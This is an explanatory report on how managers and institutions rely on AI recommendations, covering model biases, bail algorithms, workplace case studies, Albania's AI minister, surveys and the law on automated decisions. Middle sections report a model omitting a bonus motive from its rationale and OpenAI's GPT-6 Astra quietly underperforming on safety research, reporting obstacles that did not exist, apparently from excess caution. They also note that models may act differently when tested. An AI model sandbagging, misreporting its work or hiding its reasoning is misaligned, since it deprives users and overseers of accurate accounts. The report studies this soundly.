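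Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models instructions that contained deliberate mistakes. One instruction defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat accepted that definition, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected. When a manager ordered the models to invent the cause of an industrial incident, all but DeepSeek refused.

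These results come from one scenario for each kind of mistake, so they are closer to anecdotes than to measurements. Still, most of the models missed the kind of mistake that honest managers make, an unexamined premise that looks like a business target. The packaging company's overhead convention is one such premise, and a model that would refuse to falsify a report might accept it without comment.

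Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested vague briefs by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 business decisions, first with three ambiguities in each, then with one, then with none, after management experts had answered its clarifying questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the answers from one to five. Clarifying the briefs raised the average score for respecting their constraints from 3.15 to 4.53, but made no significant difference to how actionable the advice seemed. A memo based on a vague brief can therefore look as ready to implement as one based on a clear brief.

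The order of the options can affect the answer. Columbia Business School describes a study in which models compared three sets of items, such as lists of countries, and decided whether the second or third set was more like the first. An unbiased model would choose the first-listed of these two options half the time. Over 5,447 prompts, the models chose it 63% of the time, and a simpler version with 64,800 trials produced almost the same figure. These were abstract puzzles, and a strong argument for one plant would probably outweigh its position in a list. But the packaging company's analyst could check for this effect in a minute by listing plant B first and running the prompt again.

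Models may also respond to who wrote the material. According to MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, language models in one experiment preferred text by other language models 89% of the time, while people preferred it 36% of the time. If plant A's manager writes their own case for staying open and plant B's manager uses a chatbot to write one, plant B may gain an advantage unrelated to packaging.

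### Reasons that did not drive the answer

A board could correct for these biases if the model's written reasons disclosed them, but often they do not. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, which nudged the models towards A on the next question. The models' explanations systematically failed to mention this pattern and frequently argued for the wrong answer on other grounds. Those models are several generations old, but later tests have found other kinds of gaps between a model's reasoning and what it reports.

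The user may also see a model's final answer but not the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In one of So and Imas's trials, the model's reasoning included a calculation that ending the research programme would secure the chief executive's bonus, followed by a note that the bonus should not drive the decision. The rationale it sent recommended ending the programme because the lead chemist had left and profit margins were under pressure, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that a short rationale has to leave things out, so the omission does not prove concealment. In other trials, the models mentioned the bonus openly and treated it as an ordinary business reason.

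The experiments on persuasive explanations suggest that either kind of rationale could mislead a board. The surest way to find out what drove a recommendation is to change one input and see whether the recommendation changes, as So and Imas did with the reporting line. The packaging company could remove the overhead from the spreadsheet and run the prompt again, which would test the recommendation more directly than asking the model why it chose plant A.

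OpenAI found a more serious gap between a model's work and its account of that work in GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship model. Staff noticed the problem in August 2026, and OpenAI published its findings in November. Thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company as saying that, during AI safety research, Astra had been abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

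OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the work affected GPT-6 Astra's performance, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the variable names, function names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

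Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra had openly refused or written in its reasoning that it would withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points only when OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, since some tasks involved work such as training models to evade monitoring. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

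Astra did less work without telling the user, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a model's report. OpenAI tested coding, so the result does not show that a model would do the same with a memo on redundancies. It does show that the apparent purpose of a task can change the quality of the work, and that users may not be able to tell from either the finished work or the model's account of it. OpenAI acknowledges, in documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

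Test results may not carry over exactly to ordinary use, because a model may notice that it is being tested. In one comparison, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models that often reason about what a test is measuring respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice. Tests like So and Imas's are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular company will receive slanted advice.

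### Why a second model is not a second opinion

If a director puts the plant question to another company's model and gets the same answer, how much that should reassure them depends on whether the two models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they will be right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will still be right only 80% of the time when they agree.

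Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

Models also share preferences on questions that have no right answer. The seven models in the trendslop study mostly chose the same strategies. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten unlabelled responses, each typical of a different part of the world. Every model chose the Nordic response most often, but the preference was modest. The typical model chose it about one time in five, or twice the rate expected by chance. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), three models that gave advice on everyday dilemmas all ranked kindness and connection last among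 the values tested, below exploration and growth. GPT-4o had labelled each option with a single value, which is a crude way to describe a dilemma.

In the plant case, a shared preference like this could matter more than a shared factual error. Three models might all give little weight to a town's attachment to its largest employer, and a director who compared their memos would see no disagreement to investigate.

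Yet models can also disagree sharply. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared how models and organisations weigh evidence. They estimated how much weight judges gave to factors such as long delays in 1,000 European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial, then did the same for ten models' decisions on the same cases. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when the weights follow the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted how similar its weights were to the court's.

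In a second test, five models judged the same 600 applicants from an old set of German credit records. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of them a good risk, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%. A lender that chose between these models on price would also be choosing, without noticing, how many applicants to reject.

Consulting a second model can therefore mislead. Several models may agree on a fashionable question because they share a bias, and on other questions an analyst who tries enough models may find one that supports the plan. Asking someone at plant A what the memo left out would be more informative, because that person has information the models never received.

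### Where models judge as well as experts

These findings do not show that models are poor judges in general. Ozturk Birim and colleagues checked the reliability of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks by asking 16 practising managers to mark ten of the same AI-written decisions. The model's marks had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, where 1 means that both ranked the decisions in the same order. The managers agreed only weakly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.158 between any two of them.

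The comparison favours the model, because averaging 16 people's marks removes much of their inconsistency. A fairer test would have compared each manager with the average of the other 15. The managers also gave nearly everything high marks, which made it hard for their rankings to agree. The model's marks were much lower, averaging 3.53 against their 4.58, and came within one point of the managers' average only 57.5% of the time. The model ranked the answers roughly as the managers did, but a company that used its marks to decide which answers passed would have rejected work that the managers liked.

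Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had AI models and human experts rank business models, including some that people had entered in a competition. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining evaluations from several AI models and prompts tended to produce rankings that resembled the experts'. Combining evaluations evens out random variation but cannot remove a bias that all the AI models share.

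The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from forecasting, where predictions can be checked against what happens. The news agency AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the contest, which is open to people and machines. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which amounts to a tie, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A company that wants to know whether its orders will recover next year has good reason to take a well-tested forecasting system seriously.

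Models have done less well at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in most attempts, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

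Even here, the standard is what experts preferred, and the experts disagreed among themselves. A company that rejects a research proposal may never learn whether it would have worked, whereas a forecast can be checked against what happened. *Mean Articulation Machines* therefore places strategic tasks on a continuum, from those where models give real help to those where human thinking remains indispensable.

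### What accuracy leaves open

When a model's answers can be checked, a company can measure how accurate they are and rely on the model accordingly. Such answers include demand forecasts, arithmetic, and whether a document meets a written requirement. Parts of the plant decision can also be checked. For example, the company could compare the model's estimate of the cost of moving the machinery with the bill a year later.

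Even an accurate forecast does not determine a decision. Suppose two lenders use the same model, and it correctly puts an applicant's chance of default at 15%. The first lender earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €4,500 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of default is 500 ÷ (500 + 4,500), or 10%, so it refuses the loan. The second lender has the same costs but exists to support small businesses in a poor region, and it values a repaid loan as if it earned €1,500. Its break-even point is 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 4,500), or 25%, so it lends. Neither lender is wrong about the applicant's risk. If the model outputs only "refuse", its recommendation reflects the first lender's values, or something like them, and the second lender might never notice.

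Weller and Barkett's credit test illustrates the problem but does not prove it. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 52.5% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 48.3%, despite their very different approval rates. Half of the 600 applicants were good risks, so a model that ignored the evidence would be right about half the time whether it approved almost everyone or almost no one. These models had little skill at the task, and more skilled ones might not differ so much. But a lender who saw only the accuracy figures could not have known that one model turned away nearly everybody.

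An organisation that has already settled its priorities can put them in the prompt and test whether a model follows them. When Weller and Barkett described the European court's past weighting to the models, GPT-5.4-nano, which had been furthest from the court, moved from −0.21 to about 0.70 on their scale. Models that already resembled the court barely changed. The same method hardly worked for credit decisions, partly because the models did not readily adopt the weight that past decisions had given to personal characteristics.

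In those decisions, a borrower's sex and marital status counted for about as much as housing or property, and being a foreign worker counted for only slightly less. The models gave both characteristics less weight than the lender had. That was a failure of fidelity to the organisation but probably an improvement under present-day discrimination law. A lender would have to choose between those standards before it could say which model was better.

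## What field studies and surveys find in organisations

A lender that knows an applicant's risk still has to decide how much risk to accept. Judges face the same problem when they decide whether an arrested person must pay bail to go home before trial. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature gave the state's judges a recommendation on how much risk to accept, without changing the risk estimates they already had. The court records therefore show how a recommendation affects people at work when it adds no new information about the case.

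### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's court officers scored each arrested person on a 12-question checklist, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Within a day of the person arriving in jail, an officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge did not hear the exact score and usually decided within a few minutes.

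Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release everyone at low or moderate risk without demanding money. The risk checklist stayed the same, and a judge could still demand money by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

After this law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of them released that way rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share barely changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Judges learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation, because they had already heard the defendant's risk level and the recommendation applied to everyone at that level. This suggests that recommendations can affect decisions without giving people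 new information.

Some of that rise may have come from another part of the law, which required officers and judges to discuss the risk level. That discussion had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the level for the first time. Albright compared people who scored just below 14, and so received the recommendation, with people at or just above 14, who did not. After the law, those below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to go free without paying. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer people below the line had felony convictions. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is the effect of the recommendation, provided that every judge had already been hearing the risk level before the law.

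To estimate how often judges had heard the risk level before the law, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Of the people who scored 14, 16% went free without paying, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

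Albright also looked at people with no points who faced only misdemeanour (minor) charges. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk, but their chance of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the law made one kind of mistake less damaging for the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but when a judge demands money that a harmless person can't pay, that person stays in jail and nobody finds out that release would have been safe.

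An example with invented numbers shows how a recommendation could change a judge's decision. Suppose that demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and that the judge rates jailing someone as a harm of 1. If released, the defendant has a 10% chance of committing a crime or missing court, and the judge rates the resulting criticism as a harm of 8. The expected harm is 0.5 from demanding money and 0.8 from release, so the judge demands money. If the judge can answer critics by pointing to the legislature's recommendation, the criticism may rate as a harm of only 4. The expected harm from release is then 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's risk is the same.

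The court records show what judges decided but not why, so other explanations remain possible. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. Albright's wording has become more cautious. An early abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* said that the recommendations gave judges "reputational cover". The April 2025 version referred to reduced liability, and the current abstract refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

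A study of judges facing re-election gives some further support to the idea that decision-makers use AI recommendations as cover. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards the judges returned to their usual behaviour, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed throughout. But judges who wanted to look tough before an election would also detain more people, whatever the software recommended.

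After a rise of 15 points from 31%, Kentucky's judges still demanded money in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. In a 2018 brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society reported that such reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, since some of the people who no longer had to pay would have found the money and gone home anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a randomised trial of another bail tool, also found that judges did not always agree with it, whether or not they saw its advice. When the judges and the tool disagreed, the tool tended to be harsher.

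Resisting an algorithm's recommendation isn't always wise either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. If that holds elsewhere, being able to blame a recommendation for a bad outcome can sometimes improve people's decisions, because it lets them take a sensible risk they would otherwise have avoided.

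Kentucky also shows how much depends on who turns a score into advice. About 90% of defendants scored below the legislature's line of 14 points, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail. A line that matched the judges' habits would have been at 4 points. Nothing in the checklist favours either line. But the legislators set theirs in a public law, so critics knew whom to blame. The packaging company's board had no record of who decided that unit cost should come first.

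### Loan officers, seed sorters and recruiters

Unlike the judges, who could overrule the recommendation, the employees studied in *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) could not easily overrule a machine but still had to explain its decisions to someone else. Each researcher followed one organisation. They observed loan consultants at a large German bank (2019 to 2025), seed sorters at a plant-breeding company (2021 to 2023) and recruiters at a global consumer goods company (2018 to 2022), and interviewed the employees and the people who received the decisions.

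In 2017 the bank's management handed its loan decisions to a predictive model. Consultants entered a customer's data and clicked "make a decision". When the model refused a loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often made little sense to the consultants. One recalled a customer with an above-average income and no debts who was refused because of an "unstable financial situation".

Consultants feared that customers would stop valuing them if they admitted how little they decided. They kept the page of reasons to themselves and gave explanations from their own experience, whether or not these related to the model's decision. One called it "quite convenient" to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, since the customer could not check. Another told a customer that his credit history was the problem, and insisted on this even after the customer replied that he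 had no outstanding debts.

The researchers' article for managers, *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), adds that several customers noticed the officers' confusion and some moved to a competitor. These customers were misled about who had decided, but this was the reverse of decision laundering, because a person presented a machine's choice as ordinary professional judgement.

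For decades the seed sorters had judged seeds by sight and touch, until the company installed machines that examined each seed with X-rays and other imaging and sorted it immediately. The sorters now loaded and cleaned the machines, but they still had to explain the results to the supply chain managers who decided where to send each batch. Even if the model had rejected the seeds for another reason, "you say something about the color or the size," one sorter said.

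The supply chain managers soon complained that an explanation such as "colour" did not help them decide which country should get the seeds. So the sorters searched the machines' images for patterns that predicted late or uneven growth, and began to discuss these with the managers every week. The managers came to rely on these explanations, even when refusing refunds to buyers who complained. Mayer and colleagues studied whether the managers accepted the explanations, but did not test whether the model had used the patterns the sorters pointed to, so a persuasive explanation could still have been wrong.

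The recruiters' job was to choose candidates for senior managers to interview, and the managers often dismissed their choices. In 2018 the company introduced software that predicted a candidate's suitability from personality traits. Recruiters could no longer see CVs, and they rejected candidates who scored below a set threshold by clicking a "filter out" button. They put the software's scores and graphs into their presentations to managers instead of hiding its use. One recruiter said that the data would "empower" the human resources department, because managers had been challenging candidates with vague arguments. Another said they added no judgement of their own and showed the results "as objectively as possible".

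Some recruiters did not understand what they were showing. One had "no clue" why the software had picked out particular traits. Senior managers were impressed at first, then began to ask whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. In late 2019 the recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new report for each candidate. They wrote the text explaining each score and chose which groups of strong and weak employees to compare the candidate with. They also had the report flag weak traits and suggest interview questions about them.

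Managers found the new report far more useful. One manager doubted the motivation of a candidate who had divided opinion, but wanted to hire her, partly because her AI score was the highest. The report looked like the software's work, although recruiters had decided what counted as a weakness. One recruiter said their dream was to "let the tool speak for itself".

Of the three cases, this comes closest to decision laundering, although Mayer and colleagues do not use the term. The recruiters did not invent scores, and they may have believed that data made hiring fairer. But they knew that managers discounted their opinions, and they put some of those opinions into a document that seemed to have no human author. A manager who disagreed with the choice of comparison group would not have known to raise it with the recruiters.

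Mayer and colleagues explain the contrast by how much the audience respected the employees' expertise. Bank customers and supply chain managers already regarded the staff as experts, so the staff hid the AI's role. The senior managers thought they could judge candidates better than the recruiters could, so the recruiters emphasised the AI's role. If this pattern holds generally, an analyst whose opinion carries little weight with the board has more reason to write "The AI recommends A" than a finance director the board trusts. Job titles would then be a poor guide to where decision laundering happens.

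A study of three organisations cannot show how common any of this is, and the three differ in many ways besides how much respect their staff enjoy. All three used predictive models, not chatbots. Mayer and colleagues note that generative AI could help employees adapt explanations to their listeners, or let those listeners ask a machine directly, without the employee. Still, the evidence comes from long observation of people at work, and it contradicts the idea that employees pass on a model's output unchanged. The researchers also argue in Harvard Business Review that accountability becomes a problem when employees must defend decisions they cannot question.

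### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet seat to Diella, an AI system that had started that January as a chatbot helping citizens use the government's online services. Microsoft helped to launch the project, according to AP News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes Diella's main job as "independently and objectively" assessing every bid for public contracts.

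Rama himself argued that Diella was neutral. "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests," he said, in remarks quoted by McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. Albania's government publicly claimed that Diella was neutral in an area of public spending with a long record of corruption, whereas the packaging company's slide only implied that its model was neutral.

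People at the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) oversee Diella, according to the German broadcaster DW. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella made decisions autonomously. McGill International Review reports that the government did not intend to hand procurement over entirely to Diella.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director general and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). By August 2026 prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). That month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group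 (Tirana Times, 2026). These are accusations, and they concern the agency's contracts, not any assessment made by Diella, the AI minister.

The government has kept expanding the project. By mid-November 2026 it had released a video in which Diella's avatar presented a new model for centralised purchasing (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), and Rama had announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (24 Orë, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). But officials' statements suggest that most of the software's role in awarding contracts was still to come. IntelliNews wrote in August that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale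 në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

Diella is therefore weak evidence about decision laundering in practice, because there is no known contract award that it could have laundered. The case is more useful as a warning that impartiality would depend on the people who run the tender and the software. Even if Diella scored every bid accurately, an official who wanted a friend to win could write a specification that only the friend's company could meet. Diella would then correctly rank the friend's bid first. The agency that configures the system could also change what it rewards.

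Giving an AI a job title may itself have effects. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggested this for the label "AI employee", and BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) argues against describing software this way. "Minister" is a more extreme label of the same kind, but questions about Diella's work still have to go to Rama and AKSHI.

### Polls of managers and executives

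The only attempts to measure how often managers rely on AI in their decisions are polls, and companies with something to sell paid for most of them. The most detailed figures on personnel decisions come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. Resume Builder, whose website helps people write CVs, commissioned the online polling platform Pollfish in June 2025 to question 1,342 full-time American managers. All had people reporting to them, at least an associate degree (usually two years of college) and a household income of at least $75,000, and they worked at companies with more than 11 employees.

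About 65% of the managers surveyed used AI at work, and 94% of those, or about 61% of the whole sample, used it to make decisions about the people who reported to them. Most of the striking percentages are shares of this group only. The right-hand column below gives the lower figures for all the managers surveyed.

| What managers reported | Managers who use AI to manage people | All managers surveyed (calculated) |
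|---|---|---|
| Use AI to determine raises | 78% | about 48% |
| Use AI to determine promotions | 77% | about 47% |
| Use AI to determine layoffs | 66% | about 40% |
| Use AI to determine dismissals | 64% | about 39% |
| Let AI decide without human input "all the time" or "often" | 21% | about 13% |

The headline's "half of managers" is roughly right for promotions but too high for dismissals. Another heading in the report, that one in four managers have used AI to replace people who reported to them, is less defensible. In the figures below it, 46% of the managers who use AI to manage people had to assess whether it could replace a position, and 43% of those then replaced the position with AI. That is about one in five of the managers who use AI this way, or one in eight of all the managers surveyed.

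The report also does not print the full questions. It summarises the answers in phrases such as "use AI to determine raises", which could cover very different behaviour. A manager who asked ChatGPT to word a dismissal letter and one who asked it whom to dismiss might both have said yes. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), by the employment lawyers at Law and the Workplace, introduces the results with the words "If a recent survey is to be believed".

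Other answers in the poll help explain how an honest manager might launder a decision. Among respondents who used AI to manage people, 71% were confident that it could make fair and unbiased decisions about employees, but only 32% had received formal training in using it ethically for this purpose. Nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, but this is a weak safeguard because a manager who believes the model is unbiased will have fewer reasons to disagree.

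Polls of executives have similar problems. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) summarises a survey by the research arm of Capgemini, a consultancy that sells AI services. In August and September 2025 it questioned 500 senior executives in 16 countries, 100 of them chief executives, all at organisations with more than $10 billion in revenue. About one in six actively used AI in strategic decisions, and more than half used it either actively or "selectively". Another third were experimenting with it. Only 1% thought that AI could make strategic decisions on its own within three years.

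In a 2026 survey of workplace trends by Deloitte, another consultancy, 60% of executives reported using AI regularly. That figure is not directly comparable with Capgemini's, which is nearly four times smaller, because Capgemini measured "active" use in strategy. Deloitte also cites a 2023 study by the software company Oracle, in which 85% of business leaders regretted or questioned past decisions. Of those, 72% said that too much data, and too little trust in it, had stopped them from making any decision at all. Such leaders might welcome a machine that decides for them, although Oracle sells data software and had an interest in finding that they were struggling.

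Some widely repeated figures are hardly usable. Sneider cites a claim that 47% of companies' AI users based at least one major business decision in 2024 on content that the AI had made up. He rates the evidence as only moderately reliable because he could not verify how the underlying surveys worked. Even a careful survey would struggle with this question, because respondents can report only the inventions they later discovered.

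The same difficulty applies to decision laundering itself. A manager who uses a model as cover has little reason to tell a pollster, and one who sincerely takes its answer for an impartial finding doesn't know there is anything to report. Employees may see more. A lawyer told IBTimes UK that her manager ran a start-up on ChatGPT's advice, for example, but people who contact a newspaper about a bad boss are not a representative sample. Polls can therefore suggest how many managers could launder a decision, but not how many do. To count them, researchers would need to compare managers' chat histories with the reasons they later gave their staff.

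Capgemini's most relevant result is that only 11% of the executives publicly disclosed their use of AI in business decisions, which Sneider attributes to fears for their reputation. The figure does not show how often executives hide behind AI inside their organisations, because a manager can cite a model in a meeting without telling the public. The packaging company's directors, who read "The AI recommends A" on an internal slide, could truthfully have told Capgemini that they did not publicly disclose their use of AI. Executives may instead present the machine's work as their own judgement, as the German loan consultants did. That would count against the idea that they often hide behind AI, because nobody can use a model as cover without mentioning it.

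## What the law requires of the people who rely on a model

When a bank refuses a loan because of a poor credit score, the bank can say it followed the score, and the company that calculated the score can say the bank decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such a case in December 2023, giving one of the clearest legal statements of when a recommendation counts as a decision.

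### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, provides lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

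Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, everyone agreed that the scoring was automated, so the main dispute was whether a probability could be a decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. They found the effect significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and, according to the German court that had referred the case, refused loans to almost everyone whose score was too low. The judges concluded that, on those facts, calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

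The judges wanted to close a loophole. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender would not have the information to explain it. Under the ruling, a score with this much influence is unlawful unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put their own case and contest the result.

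This test depends on how closely lenders' decisions follow the scores, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not change the outcome. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the result rested on a factual finding that lenders refused loans "in almost all cases". The court did not say how far that rate could fall before a score stopped being a decision. Kentucky's judges, who still demanded money in about half of the cases where the law advised against it, were surely making their own decisions. It is less clear whether a lender is doing so if its staff overrule one score in five.

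An applicant cannot see how often a lender's staff overrule scores, so proving that they rarely do would take someone with access to the lender's records, such as a regulator. A lender could also order its staff to overrule a few scores each month, which would raise the recorded rate without improving its decisions.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what kind of explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

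None of this would help the workers at the packaging company's plant A. Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data a system has processed, and the model in that example compared plants. Article 22 could apply if the company then asked a model which of the plant's workers to keep.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When assessing this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act gives organisations more freedom than EU law does to automate decisions that do not use sensitive data, such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment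 on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The word "meaningful" ought to exclude routine approval without real review, but the Act leaves regulators, ministers and courts to decide much of what it means.

California's privacy regulator has issued more specific rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules don't apply to a business if a person is properly involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision, so merely clicking "approve" would not be enough.

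California's test is about the reviewer and the CJEU's is about the pattern of decisions, so a lender could pass one and fail the other. Suppose a trained loan officer studies every file, is free to overrule the score and follows it 98 times out of 100. The officer's involvement would probably take the lender outside California's rules, but in the EU the score would probably still count as a decision. California's approach is fairer to a lender whose staff agree with the scores because the scores are good. But it is easier to evade, because the business makes the first assessment of its own reviewers, and an officer with the right training and powers may have stopped paying attention.

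### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the task (European Commission, *Article 26*).

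The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, according to the text of Article 14 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

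Under the Act, an employee who lacks the authority to reject a recommendation could not lawfully oversee it. But neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a number of errors the reviewer must catch. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the Act, and note that the Act divides the job of reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider could meet much of its share with a warning in the manual, whereas the deployer, as the reviewer's employer, decides how many cases the reviewer must handle in a day. Testing would be needed to show whether reviewers who know about the bias catch more errors.

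People affected by many high-risk decisions can also demand an explanation of the AI's part in them, under Article 86 of the Act. The organisation may not be able to give one. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Without those records, a signature shows who was responsible for the decision, but nobody can reconstruct how it was made.

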